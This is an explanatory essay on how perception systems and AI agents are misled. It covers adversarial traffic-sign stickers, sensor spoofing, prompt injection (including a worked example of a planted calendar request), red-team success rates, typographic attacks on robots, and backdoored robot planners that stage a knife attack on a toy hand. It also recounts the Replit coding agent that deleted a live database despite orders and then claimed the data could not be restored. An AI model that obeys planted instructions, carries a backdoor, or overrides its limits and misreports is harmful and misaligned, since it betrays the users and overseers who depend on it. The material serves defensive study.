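A camera measures the colour and brightness of light at each point of an image, and a neural network turns those measurements into a label such as "stop sign". This method assumes that a new image differs from the training images only in ways that training prepared the network for, such as weather, viewing angle or ordinary dirt.

During training, the network learns to use whatever combination of pixel values separates stop signs from everything else, which may not be the red octagon and four letters that a driver looks for. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why a small change can then have a large effect. Suppose a network computes its "stop sign" score by adding up 100,000 pixel values. Lowering one value by one unit hardly affects the score, but lowering all of them by one unit reduces it by 100,000, although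 no single pixel looks different. Random specks of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about $\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316$. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of dirt on a sign and still fail on a pattern that somebody chose. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but small changes add up in them in the same way.

A change to a real sign has to work after printing, in sunlight and from a moving viewpoint, so researchers tend to use visible stickers or posters, which alter fewer pixels by larger amounts. A human driver who sees a defaced stop sign still stops. The stickers' effect on the machine doesn't depend on any wording, unlike that of printed words that a robot takes as an order.

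### From laboratory signs to cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial recognition system. Altered signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving conditions. A result from one car is weak evidence about others, though, and later tests on several models gave much less uniform results.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three published methods of using stickers to hide traffic signs from cars' recognition systems. The tests used four car models from 2023 and 2024, with stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available neural networks, as the original studies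 had. Of 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked in every run, and both involved stop signs and the same car.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Laboratory scores were also poor predictors of the outcome for a particular car. One of the two successful combinations used a method with a reported success rate of only 18.9%, while the method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked.

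Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. A sticker with a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments has only a $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ chance of hiding the sign throughout. Memory makes a fake sign more effective, because the car needs to detect it only once. If the car has a 10% chance of detecting it at each of the 20 moments, the chance that the fake sign registers is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. Successive camera images are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

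Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because no sticker worked on the one car without it, and the car that failed had it. Differences in the networks, their training or the cameras probably matter too. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, with three runs per combination, so they don't show how the cars would behave at dusk or in traffic.

The results don't support a general claim that a few stickers can blind modern cars, or that commercial systems are safe from them. Car owners cannot tell whether a given model is vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues did not name the one that was.

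### Comparing sensors

A machine with several sensors can check one against another, which helps most when they measure different physical things. Inertial sensors, for example, measure the machine's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. Their errors build up over time, so they can't replace lidar on a long drive, but they are accurate enough over short periods to expose a sudden false movement. Nagata and colleagues compared the two to detect their own lidar attacks and reduce the resulting position errors. Aircraft crews can compare a satellite position with inertial navigation and ground radio beacons, as IATA recommends.

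The benefit of a second sensor depends on the two failing independently. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. That calculation does not hold when one cause affects both.

A JMIC warning from May 2025 describes simultaneous interference with GPS, Galileo and GLONASS near the Strait of Hormuz. The interference also affected ships' electronic charts, radar plotting, identification and emergency radio equipment, which all use satellite positions. An officer who compared the chart with the identification display would have learned nothing new, because the two would have agreed. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, lists receivers that use several satellite systems among the ways to reduce the risk. These receivers can help, but IATA cautions that their effectiveness against interference across all satellite frequencies still needs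 evaluation.

An airliner's ground warning system also uses the satellite position, so an error in that position may affect both navigation and the alarm that should catch the error. IATA notes that interference can cause a false "pull up" call or suppress a real one.

Even with independent sensors, the software may trust the wrong one. *SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces several routes from a false lidar signal to a collision or a drift off course. They depend on lidar dominating sensor fusion, the step that combines readings from different sensors. A common method gives each sensor a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its usual error. Say a lidar with a usual error of 0.1 metres places the nearest obstacle at 40 metres, and a camera with a usual error of 3 metres places it at 10. The combined distance is

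$$\frac{40/0.1^2 + 10/3^2}{1/0.1^2 + 1/3^2} \approx 39.97\ \text{m}.$$

The camera was right, but its reading had almost no influence. Giving the more precise sensor more weight is sensible when errors are accidental, because lidar is more precise in ordinary use. But this weighting does not account for a sensor that has become badly wrong while its assigned error remains small.

Better software first checks whether the readings are compatible. A gap of 30 metres is ten times the camera's usual error, so the software should not average the two readings. It still can't tell from them alone which one is false. A third independent sensor may show which is wrong, or the machine may slow down or stop safely. Sato and colleagues recommend sensor fusion only as a partial defence, since cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors all have weaknesses and each added sensor gives attackers another target.

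The time available for such a comparison varies greatly between machines. In Sabouri's ratings, a wheeled robot can tolerate corrupted sensor data for more than half a second or keep working with reduced performance, while a four-legged robot can lose its balance in under 50 milliseconds. The survey found that protections for robots' communications were already in use in the field, but most defences for their perception were still experimental.

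## Can a machine be misled by what it reads or was trained on?

The words on a notice can mislead a robot even when its camera captures them accurately. An email can also mislead a machine even when it arrives unaltered from its real sender. When a language model treats text that a stranger planted as an instruction, engineers call this prompt injection. An outsider can also act much earlier, by corrupting the examples from which the model learns. Both are forms of manipulation because neither requires breaking into the running software.

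### One stream of text

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's rules, the user's request and any email or web page that the agent has opened all go into a single sequence of tokens. The model then computes

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The formula has no separate term for who wrote which token.

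Developers insert markers between the user's request and a retrieved document, and they train models to give the user priority. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and the model learned to prioritize the user from examples. No other part of the program enforces this priority, so it can fail on text unlike the training examples.

Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers found a proper fix. In SQL injection, someone types part of a database command into a field on a web form, such as the name box, and a carelessly written website passes it to the database, which executes it. A safer website sends the command and the typed text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value, even if it contains a command.

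In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the cure for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token. He thinks engineers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and he compares the model to a deputy with real authority whom an outsider can confuse into using it. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

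Better markers would not solve the problem, because an agent is only useful if what it reads can change what it does. If a delivery note lists the goods as frozen, the agent should send the pallet to the cold store. But a note giving a new delivery address might be an honest correction or an attempted theft, and the wording could be the same in both cases. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a request endlessly, so filters for known suspicious phrases don't help much either. Designers can keep trusted and untrusted text apart outside the model, which limits the damage, but the model can still be misled.

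### From a planted sentence to an action

Suppose the warehouse manager asks the stock agent to summarize the day's delivery notes. In one note, a supplier has added a sentence requesting a calendar entry for a stock count on Friday.

The program that runs the agent opens the notes and adds their text to the sequence, which already contains the manager's request and a description of the agent's tools, including the calendar. The model then predicts the next tokens, which will probably form an ordinary summary, perhaps with a remark that one note contains an odd request. However, the model may output a calendar command, because the sequence now includes both that request and a tool that could fulfil it, and in training the model saw many examples in which a request led to the use of a tool.

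The program then checks whether the command has the right format and whether the agent is allowed to use the calendar. Both checks pass, so the entry appears, even though the manager never asked for it. The next time the agent reads the calendar, it will find a stock count that looks like any other appointment and may start planning around it.

The harm depends more on the agent's permissions than on the sentence. An agent that can only read delivery notes and write summaries might produce a bad summary. If it can also read the company's mailbox and send email, it could send valuable information to an attacker. With stored passwords, it could reach other systems. An agent that pays invoices could lose money, and one that assigns jobs to the warehouse robot could set a 400 kg cart moving. David C advises designers to assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct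 access to the agent's tools.

The attacker in this example needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, and does not have to choose a victim. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarizes it. Researchers have repeatedly shown such weaknesses in working products. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes how four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude's browser extension, and one attack went through an agent's memory.

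### Measured success rates

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1. Some of its figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan had run public competitions in which people tried to plant instructions that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. It removed duplicate entries, selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, and tested them in 37 scenarios.

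Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 attempts and 1.0% with 15. Fable 5, the previous version, reached 6.5% after 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

That comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters on, while the other companies' public services may not have had similar protection. The filters redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older Claude model, but this can't explain the low rate of successful attacks, which was about the same whichever model answered.

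Scores also change as the collection of attacks grows. The Decoder reported earlier scores of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark, again after 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and somewhat different test settings, and the two models scored 4.8% and 6.5%.

### Many attempts

A low rate per attempt can still mean eventual success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

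$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real attack attempts are not independent, so the chance of at least one success can rise much more slowly than it would if they were. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card of February 2026 reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would have reached 79% by the eighth try. The actual test took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

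The most likely explanation is that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. An average of 1% could mean that every task carries a 1% risk, or that attacks always succeed on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen task would still have only a 1% chance of success. The September figures for Opus 5 are close to the second case. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios that involved a graphical interface. Five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

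Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of successful test attacks may include many near copies of the same attack. In the research the article describes, training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack.

Other kinds of dependence can help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure improves the odds of the next attempt, and one who sends a message to a thousand different agents will reach a wide range of situations, including the vulnerable ones. But repeated failures may alert the owner, who can then cut the attacker off. The 63% is therefore a reason not to dismiss small percentages, but it does not reliably predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

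### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed set of attacks can't show how well a model would withstand new ones, so its system card includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios it later used in the test. The browsing tests used attacks from earlier testing of Claude Opus 4.7.

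The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. Each entry shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
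| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and this version got through at least once in nearly every scenario. The change was even greater for Opus 5, where the success rate without injection safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5 against the earlier attacker but slightly worse against the stronger one. A published rate therefore applies to a particular model and attacker, and a ranking of models may not hold for an untested attacker.

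These attackers practised on the test scenarios themselves and could keep trying after fifty failures, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Anthropic calls the stronger version a useful stress test and does not present its rates as what users should expect. That seems fair if the attacker is a stranger sending out emails, but it is less reassuring if the attacker can buy the same agent, copy the victim's setup and practise in private.

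One of Anthropic's filters contributed to the high coding rates. The filter is meant to catch requests for help with hacking, and in the stronger test it sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted every attack, since the filter may have removed the most dangerous requests. The combined rate for both models is still the one that matters to users.

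In the browsing test, safeguards inspect what the model is about to read and block dangerous actions before they are carried out. No attack got past them in 1,100 attempts, but the true success rate could still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in $n$ independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, or 0.27% here. But successes cluster by scenario, so it is safer to count the 110 scenarios, which gives 2.7%. The attacks also came from tests on an older model, and an attacker who practised against the safeguards themselves might do better.

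The September rates describe a model that Anthropic has since replaced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement on 9 November. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its own GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison does not show how often an attacker would succeed.

David C argues that nobody can guarantee a rate of zero, and the low rates on the Gray Swan benchmark don't refute this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. An owner can accept a small risk for an agent that summarizes newsletters, but perhaps not for one that controls a forklift.

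### Robots that read their surroundings

An attacker can plant printed text where a robot's camera will capture it, such as on a wall, a box or a kitchen table. The attacker needs a chance to place the text there, but no account or network connection.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested in simulated homes whether a printed label could make a household robot fetch the wrong thing. The robot had to find an object the user named, pick it up and carry it to a given place. To recognize the object, it used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The robot compared the user's phrase with a picture of each object in view and accepted an object whose similarity score was high enough.

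Because CLIP represents pictures and words in the same space, words written on an object can influence how CLIP identifies it more than the object's appearance does. Researchers call exploiting this a typographic attack. Unlike with the planted calendar request, the robot doesn't treat the words as an order. It follows the user's order but mistakes one object for another.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). In 37 of those, it took the label itself. In the other three, it took a knife standing in front of the label.

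The error lasted because once the robot accepted a false identification, it stored the result in its three-dimensional map of the home and did not check it again. In several runs, it saw the label, kept exploring for several seconds and then came back to pick up the label, relying only on the stored entry.

A stricter threshold would not have helped. Wrong objects normally scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the objects the user wanted between 0.28 and 0.30. The labels scored in the same range as the wanted objects, so any threshold high enough to reject the labels would also have rejected those objects.

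Iranmanesh and Liu measured the 67.8% on a robot whose software they had modified. The original software recognized objects with a network that printed words do not fool, and they added CLIP to represent newer designs that depend on it. They had first confirmed the weakness in another CLIP-based machine, but it could only navigate. The simulator also simplified grasping and did not model physical contact.

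Without any attack, the robot completed the whole task in only 10 of 1,199 available runs, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu kept these 59 runs so that they could attribute any new mistake to the label. That is sound, but it leaves open how a robot that usually succeeds would behave. They also placed the labels where the robot would see them clearly, and before it saw the real object. A visitor who left a piece of paper on a random shelf would probably mislead the robot less often.

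Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, a study that placed specially designed signs in front of robots steered by models that process both images and language. The signs misled real robotic vehicles more than 87% of the time. CHAI optimized both the wording and the look of the signs, which takes more skill than printing a label. Another study they cite, SCAM, tested the effect of handwritten notes on 99 models that combine vision and language. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, but the drop ranged from under 3 points to 66, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

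### Corrupted training

A robot's owner can throw away a misleading label or delete a false map entry, but damage done in training is harder to undo because it stays in the model.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Sometimes this simply makes the model worse. If someone labelled pictures of shelves wrapped in reflective film as open floor, a warehouse robot trained on them might drive into such shelves whenever it encountered them. Ordinary testing would have a good chance of revealing the problem.

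A backdoor is harder to find. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an unusual word or a mark in an image. Some training examples pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, while the rest train the model to do its normal job. The two behaviours don't conflict, so the model can learn both. An owner could try ten thousand ordinary requests and get good answers to all of them, because none contained the trigger.

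In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built backdoors of this kind into task planners for household robots, which turn a request, such as making coffee, into a list of steps. In their setup, many robots share one large language model on a central server. Each robot has a small set of trained numbers, called a soft prompt, which it sends with every request to adapt the shared model to its own work. MuTRAP corrupts only the soft prompt, so an inspection of the central model would find nothing wrong.

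The attacker in this study either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or has access to the training process, but can't change the robot's hardware or the central model. Someone must later get the trigger into a request, so the attack needs access both during training and while the robot is at work. A contractor who prepares training data and later talks to the robot could have both kinds of access, but a stranger on the internet usually wouldn't.

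MuTRAP gives each planner several triggers, any of which can activate the backdoor. This makes it harder to detect, because some defences look for a single word with an unusually strong link to one bad outcome.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, they produced the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, their accuracy on ordinary requests was 99.4% to 100%. In a further test with 20 triggers, even the least effective one worked 98.1% of the time, and ordinary words set off the backdoor in at most 1.6% of cases. These figures measure the written plans, before a robot carries them out.

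The researchers also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator to see whether an owner would notice a difference. Across six everyday tasks, all five models had a slightly higher average success rate with the backdoor than without it. This small rise is probably noise, because results for single tasks varied widely, with some rising by more than 40 percentage points and others falling by more than 30. An owner who looked only at averages would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

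Al Nahian and colleagues staged the physical demonstration with a robot arm on a mobile base, facing a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger to the request. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and used it on the toy hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but one staged demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate. The seven models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and newer models have since surpassed them. The researchers leave defences to future work.

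Inspecting training data can miss an attack, because a batch of poisoned data can look harmless when tested alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a backdoor when training also includes clean, contrasting data. Engineers had generally expected clean data to weaken the poison, or at least not to strengthen it. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned data showed a harmless hidden behaviour in none of its responses to prompts with the trigger. With clean data added, the behaviour appeared in 72% of those responses, and still in none of the responses to prompts without the trigger. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

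An auditor who trained a test model on a suspicious batch and saw nothing unusual could therefore approve data that would do harm in the full training set. Clarke and colleagues mostly used small language models and controlled the entire training set. The effect might be much harder to produce for an outsider who could supply only part of the data and did not know what the owner would add.

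## How unpredictable are machines that nobody attacks?

A machine can behave unpredictably even with clean training data, accurate sensors and no intruder. Suppose a manager sends a warehouse robot to fetch the blue cart from dock four every morning for a month. If the robot sometimes brings the wrong cart although the order never changed, it lacks consistency. If it succeeds every morning until somebody says "bay four" instead of "dock four", it lacks robustness. It might also report 95% confidence even when it is likely to fail, so that nobody has a reason to check. Each of these problems needs its own test, because a machine can do well on one and badly on another.

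### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that erased the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent produced text saying that it had "panicked" and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin then restored it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Business Insider and Tom's Hardware covered the case.

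No attacker took part. The agent had permission to delete the database the whole time, and the order to change nothing was only text in the model's input. The agent's explanation about panic is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates explanations, like any other text, by predicting likely words. Nobody has published repeat runs, so it is unclear whether the same conversation would lead to a deletion half the time or once in ten thousand runs.

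*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of an agent that looked capable in tests and failed in use. Rabanser and colleagues believe testers could have found the weakness beforehand by rewording the instructions and checking whether the ban on deletion still held. That is plausible but easier to say in hindsight, since the testers would have had to think to check that ban among many others.

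### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program around it turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the token with the highest score. Developers often keep some randomness because it can improve the results.

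Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server processes several people's requests in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions according to the batch's size and shape. The last digit of a token's score can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, that digit determines which one is chosen, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

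Varying server load is the primary reason a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, according to a finding from the company Thinking Machines Lab quoted by Willison (2025). Engineers used to blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins. Rounding matters most when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effect was negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

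An operator can force the server to add numbers in the same order every time, but this makes it slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%, down from the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab reported for its own version.

Knowing that a machine computes the same output from the same input every time does not help people foresee what it will do in a situation it was not trained for. A neural network produces an output for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. For example, a robot could drive into reflective film the same way every time, and the first collision would still be a surprise.

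Long tasks add another source of variation, because small risks build up over many steps. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of a ruinous mistake, only 37% of 100-step tasks would succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses such a model but points out that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Real mistakes therefore cluster, so many runs can be flawless while a few go badly wrong.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes unpredictable behavior in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was, so a larger memory might not prevent them. Several machines working together can also fail in ways that none of them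 would alone.

### Two machines that score 80%

Suppose two machines attempt the same ten tasks many times. Machine A always fails the same two tasks and succeeds at the other eight. Machine B fails each task 20% of the time, at random. Both have an average success rate of 80%, which is often the only figure in a published ranking.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such machines by a metric called outcome consistency. If $p$ is the share of runs in which a machine succeeds at a given task, outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. It is 1 if the machine always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. For machine A, $p$ is either 1 or 0 on each task, so its outcome consistency is 1. For machine B, $p$ is 0.8 on every task, so its outcome consistency is $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$.

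Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question: how much of a machine's error is a steady mistake (bias), and how much comes from variation between runs (variance)? Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure the error as the average squared distance from 1. For a single task, this splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

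Machine B's error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. For machine B, it is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Machine A also has an average error of 0.20, but all of it comes from two tasks on which its results never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Machine A is easier to guard against when a failure is irreversible. A single run through the ten tasks shows which two it fails, and the owner can give those to a person. A single run of machine B will also show about two failures, but they don't predict which tasks will fail tomorrow. Machine B has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row at a task, and the risk of failure on the sixth attempt is still 20%. Its owner has to check every result or limit the damage that any task could do.

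This advantage depends on recognizing the two tasks that fail, which is easy if they are numbered on a test sheet but harder if the cause is low sun in one aisle. An attacker can also trigger a repeatable failure at will.

Machine B is easier to improve if repeating a task does no harm. A majority vote of three independent attempts is right about 90% of the time ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$), whereas machine A stays at 80% after any number of votes. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions: the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. They add that this is often impractical for a machine that acts in the world. A robot cannot undo a collision, for example, although it can plan its route three times before it moves.

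Removing the randomness would turn machine B into something like machine A. If it always repeated its first attempt at each task, it would still fail two tasks in ten on average, but they would be the same two every time, so a tester could find them. Repeatability helps a robot less than a software agent, because no two camera images are identical.

If machine A claims 80% confidence on all ten tasks, it is perfectly calibrated, since it succeeds at 80% of them, but the claim doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. If it claims 100% on the eight tasks it completes and 0% on the two it fails, it is still calibrated, and its confidence also separates successes from failures, which Rabanser and colleagues call *discrimination*. They measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Machine B cannot tell in advance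 which attempts will fail, because every attempt carries the same risk, but it might detect a failure afterwards by checking its work.

### Five runs of the same task

Rabanser and colleagues applied 12 metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. From GAIA they used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

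| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions and resources used | Outcome consistency was low in every model; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness (3) | How much success drops after tool failures, format changes or rewording | Most models coped well with failures and new formats; sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
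| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The combined score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over the two years, although the models became much more accurate. The team left safety out of the score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

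For many models, a change of wording caused more trouble than a broken tool, the reverse of what one would expect. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, while a GAIA agent has the whole web available and may read a reworded question slightly differently and start a different search. A warehouse with marked lanes and a short list of permitted orders probably gives its machines some of the same protection.

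On the GAIA benchmark, models became better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, nearly all the agents were overconfident. For most of them, accepting only the results with the highest stated confidence worked no better than picking at random. The models gave these ratings after finishing a task, so an owner could not have used them to decide whether to start it.

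The combined score has several limitations. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, which left them little room to rise. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but a weak model can also score high on consistency by failing almost everything. Five runs is also a small sample, which tends to make a machine look more uniform than it is. For machine B, the formula would give about 0.49 on average after five runs, although the true value is 0.36.

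The team set the temperature to zero where it could, which may make the agents look more repeatable than they are in ordinary use. It ran each benchmark with only one agent program, so the same models might give different results with other programs.

Later measurements on newer models also show large differences between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks in October 2026. Experienced engineers wrote the tasks, and the team picked ones that were hard for current models.

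| Model | Tasks solved in full at least once | Tasks solved in full all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 |

The two leading models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had average scores too close to tell apart statistically when partial credit was included, but they would suit different owners. Opus 5.5 solves more tasks if the owner can run several attempts and check them, while GPT-6 Astra is the better choice if the owner has only one attempt. Fable 5.1 varied most within single tasks, but its average over all 100 tasks barely changed from one round of runs to the next because its ups and downs cancelled out, as machine B's would over enough tasks. A steady average therefore doesn't show that a model will be reliable on any single job. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these counts exaggerate how erratic the models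 would be at routine work.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested whether recorded successes would happen again. They ran 50 professional tasks five times with each of five models and graded each result as pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks whose grade changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands, 68 of 180 recorded passes changed to a fail in at least one of the five runs. Some of these changes are to be expected, since machine B, after passing a task once, has only a 41% chance of passing it in all of the next four runs.

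The instability figures also vary between rounds of tests. An earlier round on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found changes in 25% of 87 tasks. The later round used 50 of those tasks with the same configuration and found changes in 46%. Sediqin and colleagues published both results and note that more repeats would give a firmer estimate. The number of runs needed depends on how much harm a failure could do.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs separate study because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they accept that a machine that always succeeds is automatically consistent. The counts for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra support them, since the model that solved more tasks at least once was the less dependable of the two. They also argue that agents should have to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful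 to a programmer who reviews its work but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

### The "hot mess" dispute

Much writing on AI risk assumes that a very capable machine with a wrong goal would pursue it consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that a machine might instead behave like people, whom he called "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior". He later tested the idea with Hägele and colleagues in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper about how advanced machines will fail.

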